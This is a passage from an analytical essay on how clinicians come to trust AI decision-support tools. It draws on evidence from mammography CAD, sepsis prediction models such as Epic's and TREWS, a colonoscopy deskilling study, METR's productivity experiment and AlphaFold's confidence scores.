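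*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) found that trust among 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina was conditional and developed over time. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026), 22 professionals tied their trust to transparency, but also to local testing, their institution's endorsement and clear rules about who is accountable.

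These interviews are better evidence of how clinicians expect to come to trust AI than of how they have done so. None of the Australian clinicians had used an AI-driven decision tool, although 11 had used simpler ones. The HIV staff saw a static mock-up with three patients, with illustrative risk levels filled in by the researchers. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as people gain experience. This is plausible, and it fits the argument in *Attitudinal Tensions* that people who trust a system stop reading its explanations. But the researchers interviewed each clinician once, for 45 to 60 minutes, so they could not observe the change.

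In the Emory survey, clinicians who had used AI had 0.79 times the odds of trusting it with a stable patient compared with those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 2.69). The sample of 57 people is too small to tell whether experience reduces or increases trust, and either effect could be large. Even a large survey could not easily show whether using AI changes trust, because people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it. Among the 22 who had used AI at work, 17 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations, but 12 named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption.

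Trust is less prominent in reports from hospitals that have introduced AI than in the interviews. Chomutare, Tejedor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Healthcare*, reviewed 19 studies of real implementations published between 2015 and 2021. They counted 57 factors that had helped, including 27 related to managing the project and involving staff and eight related to evaluation and testing. Trust and transparency accounted for five of the 36 barriers, behind difficulties connecting the AI to other systems (seven) and problems with data (six).

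These numbers measure how often researchers mentioned a factor, not how much it mattered. None of the studies reported management as a barrier, perhaps because some of the researchers had helped to run the projects. Still, the review suggests that a hospital can fail to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to its doctors' trust in it. Hospitals and companies also use AI without explaining it. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% had received explanations of the recommendations of AI systems in routine use.

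### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians interpret explanations that disagree. They used a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning alarm. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods.

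The tool correctly predicted both patients' alarms. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm as the top factor, but the second method did not include it among its three factors. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would have to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway.

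That is a reasonable attitude to an alert that only sends someone to the bedside, where the nurse can take the patient's blood pressure herself, whichever vital sign the explanation names. It would be less reasonable if the system recommended a treatment. One senior doctor in the study made a similar distinction, trusting such a tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

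However, when an alert appears, the nurse doesn't know whether it is correct. Rahman and colleagues chose only correct alerts, so they could not tell whether the two methods disagree more often about false alarms. If they do, disagreement would be a useful warning that an alert may be false, and a clinician who had learned to ignore disagreement would miss it.

The clinicians also judged explanations mainly by plausibility. Twelve said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own reasoning, and one neonatal doctor preferred a method because it fitted the doctor's "ground truth". But the vital sign that sets off an alarm may not be the one the model responded to hours earlier. If the model responded to fast breathing in a patient whose blood pressure later fell, an explanation that named breathing would be faithful, even though low blood pressure set off the alarm.

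Testing a tool by whether it agrees with the clinician has another drawback. A tool that always agrees with her may be accurate, but she will learn nothing from it. She benefits most when it correctly disagrees with her, and its explanation may then seem strange to her.

### Building tools for pulmonary hypertension

For *If You’re Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi interviewed seven people in 2019 who were building AI tools for the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disease that shortens lives and that doctors often diagnose late. They were two clinicians, a consultant nurse, a radiologist, a computer scientist, a data scientist and a biomedical scientist.

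They were developing three tools for a specialist centre at a British teaching hospital. One searched hospital records for patients at risk, a second looked for signs of the disease in MRI scans of the heart, and the third looked for them in blood samples. All three were at the proof-of-concept stage, so no doctor was yet using them to diagnose patients.

Clinicians and developers worked together on validating the imaging tool from the start, although validation is often the last step in development. The developers trained the tool on scans that doctors had labelled with a diagnosis. The radiologist trusted a label if a team of specialists had discussed the patient and recorded its conclusion. Labels from old clinical databases were less certain, so some scans needed a new diagnosis before the developers could use them. Trust in the data depended partly on trust in the colleagues who had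 produced it, as Hardwig argued of science in general.

The computer scientist then divided the data into ten parts, trained the tool on nine of them and had it predict the labels in the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. The radiologist asked questions about the results and suggested ways to visualise the features the tool used. The computer scientist said that these conversations inspired work on making the model easier to interpret. Explanations were useful here because they gave two experts something to discuss while they could still change the model.

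A clinician helped the data scientist choose diagnostic codes for the tool that searched hospital records, so that the comparison group was relevant. A good result can be meaningless if the comparison group is poorly chosen. For example, pulmonary hypertension makes people breathless, so a tool tested against healthy people could score well simply by detecting breathlessness. Doctors need to distinguish patients with the condition from those who are breathless for other reasons. The data scientist said that without clinical insight the final model would be "just so trivial".

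The participants said that trust grew because the clinicians saw this work. The data scientist considered it "priceless" that the clinicians had seen when the developers were worried about a result and when the developers had resolved the problem. One clinician compared questioning the tool's output with questioning a patient, who may give an unclear account without being dishonest.

The same clinician introduced the developers to about eight specialists from centres across the UK. The specialists made many criticisms but agreed to collaborate, and signed a letter that the developers gave to NHS Digital, the body that managed national health data. Winter and Carusi conclude that trust supports meaningful validation as well as resulting from it. The developers needed other doctors' cooperation to gather more evidence, and one doctor's confidence in the project helped them get it.

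The clinicians had some good reasons for their trust. Correcting labels and choosing a suitable comparison group can improve a tool and make its test fairer, and people who watch developers deal with bad results get some evidence of whether they hide them. These reasons are weaker for a specialist who hears about the project from a respected colleague. But the specialists had agreed only to help test the tool, which requires less evidence than using it on patients.

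The main test of the imaging tool used different parts of the same dataset, which specialists had labelled, so it could not expose an error those specialists shared. The data scientist said the team had not yet tested the records tool prospectively, by flagging current patients and waiting six or twelve months to see who received a diagnosis.

Even that test would be hard to interpret for a disease that doctors often miss. Suppose the tool flagged 100 patients and 20 received a diagnosis within a year. The other 80 would include false alarms and people with undiagnosed disease. Inviting all 80 for tests would separate the two groups, but the team had to consider the risks and ethics of doing so.

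Winter and Carusi relied on interviews and did not watch the collaboration. Everyone they interviewed had helped develop the tools and had reason to think well of the process. A doctor who had declined to take part might have described it differently.

### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, a tool for detecting sepsis early, had reached clinical use at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Winter and Carusi summarise research on the tool by Madeleine Clare Elish, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Mark Sendak and colleagues.

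The standard definitions of sepsis were inadequate for predicting which patients were at risk while doctors were still treating them, so clinicians and statisticians worked together to refine the criteria and the model's variables. According to Winter and Carusi, clinicians came to trust the model through demonstrations that it worked, within their relationships with its developers. Elish and Watkins describe validation in use as a feedback loop between clinical expertise and the model's predictions.

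This supports the view that communities build trust through testing and shared work, but it also shows why the testing needs some independence. When a team changes its definition of sepsis, it changes which of the model's outputs count as right. The new definition may identify patients in time to treat them, or it may only make the model look more accurate. Comparing deaths or organ failure before and after the tool's introduction would be a better test, because those outcomes don't depend on the team's definition.

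### How colleagues explain themselves in breast cancer care

In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) observed medical staff at work. They draw on their earlier studies of breast cancer care, including the British screening programme, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

A radiologist compares two views of the breast, examines details with a magnifying glass and measures features with her fingers. She records her decision on a form with a short comment, which the second radiologist can read. One comment was just "new". Another radiologist would understand why a new feature matters, but the patient probably would not.

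After screening, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and administrative staff meet to plan each cancer patient's treatment. The responsible clinician summarises the patient's history, the radiologist presents the images, and the pathologist reports on the tissue samples. The clinician then proposes a treatment or discusses the options with the others, and records the decision. Anyone with relevant knowledge can add to the discussion or correct an error, and surprising results can lead to debate.

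The meetings also use the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score calculated from factors such as the tumour's size and grade. The score is a formula, not an AI system, but its use shows how a team can consider a number without relying on it alone. Staff weigh it along with the type of tumour, the lymph nodes and what they know about the patient.

Procter and colleagues argue that people who share training and expectations usually understand one another's actions without an explanation. They ask for one when something is unclear or unexpected, and if it doesn't help, the person explaining can rephrase it. A heat map can't be adapted in this way for a puzzled surgeon, because it shows every viewer the same picture. A chat assistant can rephrase its answer, but the new version may be no more faithful than the first.

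In such a meeting, a doctor may need an explanation even if she fully trusts the AI, because she is accountable for the treatment and has to justify it to her colleagues. This is a separate argument for explanations, similar to the one that people need reasons to contest a decision. Using explanations this way makes their faithfulness more important, since a convincing but unfaithful one could persuade a whole team. One junior doctor in the Australian interviews worried that colleagues would use AI outputs as "bargaining chips", because people would trust data in black and white over someone's intuition.

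### Radiologists and unexplained prompts

Procter and colleagues had also observed radiologists using a prototype meant to replace the first reader of mammograms. The prototype marked suspicious areas but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to work out why it had marked each one and whether to act on it. One dismissed a row of marks as being on "innocent things". Another thought a mark was on an artefact, a flaw in the image, and recalled that the system often marked artefacts along the edge of the film.

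With experience, the radiologists formed a set of expectations about how the system behaves, which Procter and colleagues call its "biography". This is a small-scale example of trust earned through use, though experience can also lower trust, since a radiologist may learn which marks to ignore as well as which to take seriously. The researchers warn that this biography was likely to be partial and inaccurate because the radiologists based it on the system's behaviour, without detailed knowledge of how it worked.

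The prototype did not improve screening in real-world settings, and nobody adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to its lack of explanations. But they did not observe a version with explanations, and the failure to improve screening was reason enough to reject the prototype. If many of its marks were on harmless features, explanations might only have helped radiologists dismiss those marks faster. The prototype is also old, and a system with fewer false alarms would give radiologists fewer marks to dismiss.

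Relying on one person's experience is most dangerous when the errors that matter are rare. If one in 200 marks along the edge of the film is a real cancer, a radiologist who has seen 100 such marks has about a 61% chance of having seen no cancers among them. She could honestly tell a new colleague that marks at the edge are always harmless, and the department might adopt this as a rule.

Procter and colleagues suggest that radiologists would need to share, annotate and curate what they learn about a system. In the example, if ten radiologists pooled 1,000 edge marks, the chance that at least one of the marks was a cancer would be better than 99%. They would recognise it only if the department followed up the women whose marks they had dismissed and recorded who turned out to have cancer.

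## Performance records of systems that people came to trust

### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, an older technology of the same kind as the mammography prototype that Procter and colleagues watched radiologists use, marks possible masses and specks of calcium on a mammogram. A radiologist usually reads the image first, then checks the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid clinics extra for using it. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, its use with digital screening mammograms in the US rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

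Halfway through that rise, *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared results from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of them introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

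After the seven clinics introduced CAD, their specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. That is about 128 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, up from 98. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton called it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was sure of its benefits.

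Seven clinics is a small sample, and their radiologists had only recently started using CAD, so they may not yet have learned which marks to ignore. Other researchers got better results. A 2008 study by Gromet found that CAD helped a radiologist working alone to find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial with 31,057 women in which one reader using CAD found nearly the same number of cancers as two readers.

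In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) largely answered the objection about inexperience by using later data. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
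| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The false alarms that worried Fenton had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, but CAD brought no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. The study did not assign mammograms at random, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, a dataset this large would probably have revealed a large benefit.

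Radiologists could use CAD for years without discovering this. In Fenton's data, about 5.5 mammograms in 1,000 came from women with cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 a year therefore sees about 27 cancers and, at a sensitivity of 85%, misses about four. If CAD led her to find one more or one fewer each year, she could not distinguish the change from luck. She would remember a tumour she had overlooked until the software marked it, but she would be much less likely to know about a woman she cleared too quickly because the software had marked nothing. She also never finds out what she would have decided about the same film without CAD.

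### A randomised trial in Swedish screening

Newer AI for mammography has a much better record, based on a trial with a comparison group, which individual radiologists lack. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University.

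Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The higher detection rate is encouraging but not decisive, because screening also finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

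*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly meets that standard. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. But sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

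Two radiologists already read every film in the control group, so information from the AI probably helped the readers find the extra cancers. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of knowing which films had high risk scores. To a radiologist, the marks may look much like those of the older software. She can learn from the trial, but not from the marks themselves, that a system with such marks worked well in Swedish screening.

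### The Epic sepsis model

US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before outsiders had tested it thoroughly, much as clinics had done with CAD. About 56% of US hospitals and health systems use medical records software from Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside that software and calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

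Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 63%, measured on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

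At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays to reach one patient whose treatment an alert might have improved.

Most of the gap between 63% and Epic's figures came from what counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

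The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites later figures showing that the model scored 87% over the whole stay, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent success came from picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

An explanation might not have exposed this. The original model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a faithful list of important features could have included them. Many doctors would have found that plausible, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. To see the problem, a doctor would have had to ask when the order was placed and who had already noticed the infection by then. The Michigan researchers found it by changing when they scored the predictions.

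Hospital managers and ward staff seem to have trusted the model to different degrees. According to the same commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Most alerts were false, and staff may have learned this from experience, but the commentary also attributes the figure to workload. Like trust, distrust that comes from use can be indiscriminate, because people who ignore nearly all alerts will also ignore some that are right.

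### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four American health systems. The new version did better in all four systems, with an AUC between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original.

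To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 82% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 85% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 90% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 92% | 20% |

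A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but would catch far fewer at Michigan, which needs a threshold of 14 to reach the same sensitivity. A hospital therefore cannot rely on another hospital's record, even for the same product. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing and worse at specialist centres, where patients are more complicated and often develop sepsis later in their stay. It also had no usable score for some patients, because it is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a blood count was available.

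The new version's measured accuracy also depends on which scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured an AUC of 86% when they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 62% when they evaluated every score separately. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay. The second is more useful to a nurse who has just received an alert and wants to know whether the patient is in danger now.

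The 2026 validation has a weakness that affects any test of a system already in use. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the treatment they prompted. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis at each site had not changed from earlier years, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care. More than 100 organisations were also still using the original version, although its replacement was better at every site in the study. Its performance doesn't explain their continued use of it, but habit or the cost of switching may.

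### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and studied both its patients and the clinicians who used it. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital described working with TREWS. They had used it for at least several months, so they knew the system they were discussing, unlike most of the clinicians in the interviews described earlier.

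None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS. It combines many patterns in a patient's history and condition into a single score, but some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think knowing how it had assessed a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at its measures of feature importance. Their trust came from watching how it behaved with different patients, from the recommendations of colleagues and department heads, and from validation studies. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own.

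The developers had also made the alerts easier to check. At the clinicians' request, TREWS sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so doctors had something to look for at the bedside. This probably delayed some alerts, but it fits the evidence from the maze experiments that people use advice better when they can verify it easily. The clinicians said, reasonably, that they would act on a warning before symptoms appeared only if they had evidence from a trial or had seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed the alert.

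Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS, a sepsis alert system that clinicians came to trust, caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated were sepsis. These rates look much better than those of Epic's original model, but the hospitals and definitions differed, so the two are not directly comparable. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, and that use of the tool was associated with a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order.

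The most important results concern deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*). After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19% lower in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

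TREWS was running for every patient in this comparison, so the study measures the difference between prompt and slow responses to an alert, not how many patients would have died in a hospital without TREWS. The responses were not randomized either. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is quiet, or because the patient has textbook symptoms that any doctor would treat. In the 2021 study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts when a patient's case was complex or the symptoms were unusual, and such patients may well be more likely to die however fast anyone responds. The adjustments for severity should remove some of this difference in risk, but only the part that hospital records capture.

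*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence by calling the study a trial, when it was a cohort study. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology, and one of those researchers founded the company. Such financial ties are common in medical research, but they add to the case for an independent trial.

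Evidence on other sepsis alerts is encouraging but does not settle the question for TREWS. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that mortality was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had measured what happened to patients in practice. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. Earlier antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but faster treatment alone does not show that fewer patients died.

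The clinicians had better grounds for trusting TREWS than the hospitals had for trusting Epic's first model. They had seen TREWS outperform their old alert, they could check it at the bedside, and they asked about validation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the early involvement of nurses and doctors, as *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* does for Sepsis Watch. But TREWS and Epic's model differed in many other ways, including their data and definition of sepsis, so nobody can tell how much of the credit this involvement deserves.

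### How well people judge a tool's effect on their own work

The TREWS clinicians thought that the system helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) compared beliefs of this kind with measured working times. The study came from METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

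Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

This error is larger than any the radiologists could have made about CAD without noticing, and it concerns something people experience directly. But a developer does each task only once, so she has to compare the time it took with her guess about how long it would have taken without AI. If AI makes the work less tiring, or lets her do something else while it writes code, she may think the work took less time than it did.

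The sample was small, and the developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. Many were new to Cursor, the code editor that most of them used for the AI tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's estimates right after using a tool than about what they would have believed after years of feedback. It also tested tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much today's tools speed people up.

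*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the measurement with newer tools. Developers from the original study now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment had lost some of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without it.

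The hospitals that could not run Epic's models silently were in a similar position. Once people depend on a system, they are reluctant to work without it, even for a test, so it becomes harder to make the comparison that could justify their trust. It is much easier to run the trial before the system becomes routine, as the MASAI researchers did.

### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

Using a system for a long time can also change the user. Several clinicians who used TREWS worried that colleagues would come to rely on such tools and stop assessing patients properly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

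During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can watch the same video and draw a box around anything that resembles one. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those they performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

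| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had become used to the AI's boxes were less focused and motivated when they searched without them.

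The comparison has serious weaknesses. After the AI arrived, the centres did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without it, so the patients examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, but other differences could remain. Critics also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which might have left doctors more rushed or tired.

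The last row of the table supports these criticisms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that randomised trials have provided strong evidence that AI helps in colonoscopy. Yet these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose that much. It seems at least as likely that some other change, such as in the patients or the workload, lowered the rates in both groups.

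The study is therefore weak evidence that doctors lost skill, but it is a reason to test whether they do. A better test would give AI to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then have both groups work without it for a while. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a doctor to catch an AI's mistakes. A hospital might find that its doctors and an AI system perform excellently together, but if the doctors gradually lose the ability to find what the system misses, that result will go out of date even though the software has not changed.

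### AlphaFold's confidence colours

AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. The public database colours each part of the predicted structure by the system's confidence in it: dark blue for very high, light blue for high, yellow for low and orange for very low. Outsiders can check whether the colours are accurate.

The colours represent a number from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, called pLDDT. It is the network's forecast of how well that part of its structure would score if somebody compared it with an experimental one. The score, lDDT, looks at the distances between an atom and its neighbours, and counts how many of them the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four shares:

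lDDT = (s₀.₅ + s₁ + s₂ + s₄) / 4

If a prediction gets 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the distances right at the four levels, its score is about 84. A forecast score above 90 is dark blue, 70 to 90 is light blue, 50 to 70 is yellow, and anything lower is orange.

Scientists had a good way to test such predictions long before AlphaFold. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has collected the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or soon will, but have not yet published. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The groups cannot tune their methods to results they have not seen, and they cannot report only their successes.

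AlphaFold2 won the 2020 protein structure prediction competition, CASP14, by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The paper also compares AlphaFold2's confidence scores with its measured accuracy on 10,795 protein chains from structures more recent than the training data. Average confidence was close to average accuracy, and the correlation across chains was 0.76. Chains with higher confidence were therefore usually predicted more accurately, but there were many exceptions.

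*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) looked more closely at the exceptions. It compared predictions directly with X-ray data from 102 protein crystals, to avoid assuming that the published structures were right. Many predictions matched the data remarkably well. But even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experimental structures, and about 10% of them contained substantial errors.

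This finding makes the colours more useful, because a biologist now knows roughly how often dark blue is wrong. A doctor with a saliency map usually has no comparable figure, because the map contains no prediction about the patient that a later test could contradict. AlphaFold's colours are forecasts about the structure itself, so an experiment can prove them wrong, and many experiments have shown how far to rely on them. The colours do not explain how the network reached its prediction, but a biologist can use them without knowing that.

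The same test could in principle support confidence colours on a chest X-ray or beside a chat assistant's answer. Somebody would have to compare the colours with the right answers in many new cases, preferably before the developer had seen those answers. This is harder in medicine than in protein science, because the right diagnosis may be disputed or take years to emerge. A hospital's patients also change, while a protein with a given sequence folds in much the same way in every laboratory.

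Even for proteins, the record covers only what the confidence score is meant to measure. High confidence in two parts of a protein does not mean that AlphaFold has placed them correctly relative to each other, and the database has a separate display for that. The basic model also does not account for drug molecules or metal ions that change the protein's shape. A biologist who wants to know which stretch of a protein is stable enough to study can reasonably rely on the colours. But a biologist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a dark blue region should first determine the pocket's structure by experiment, because an error of one or two ångströms could ruin the design.
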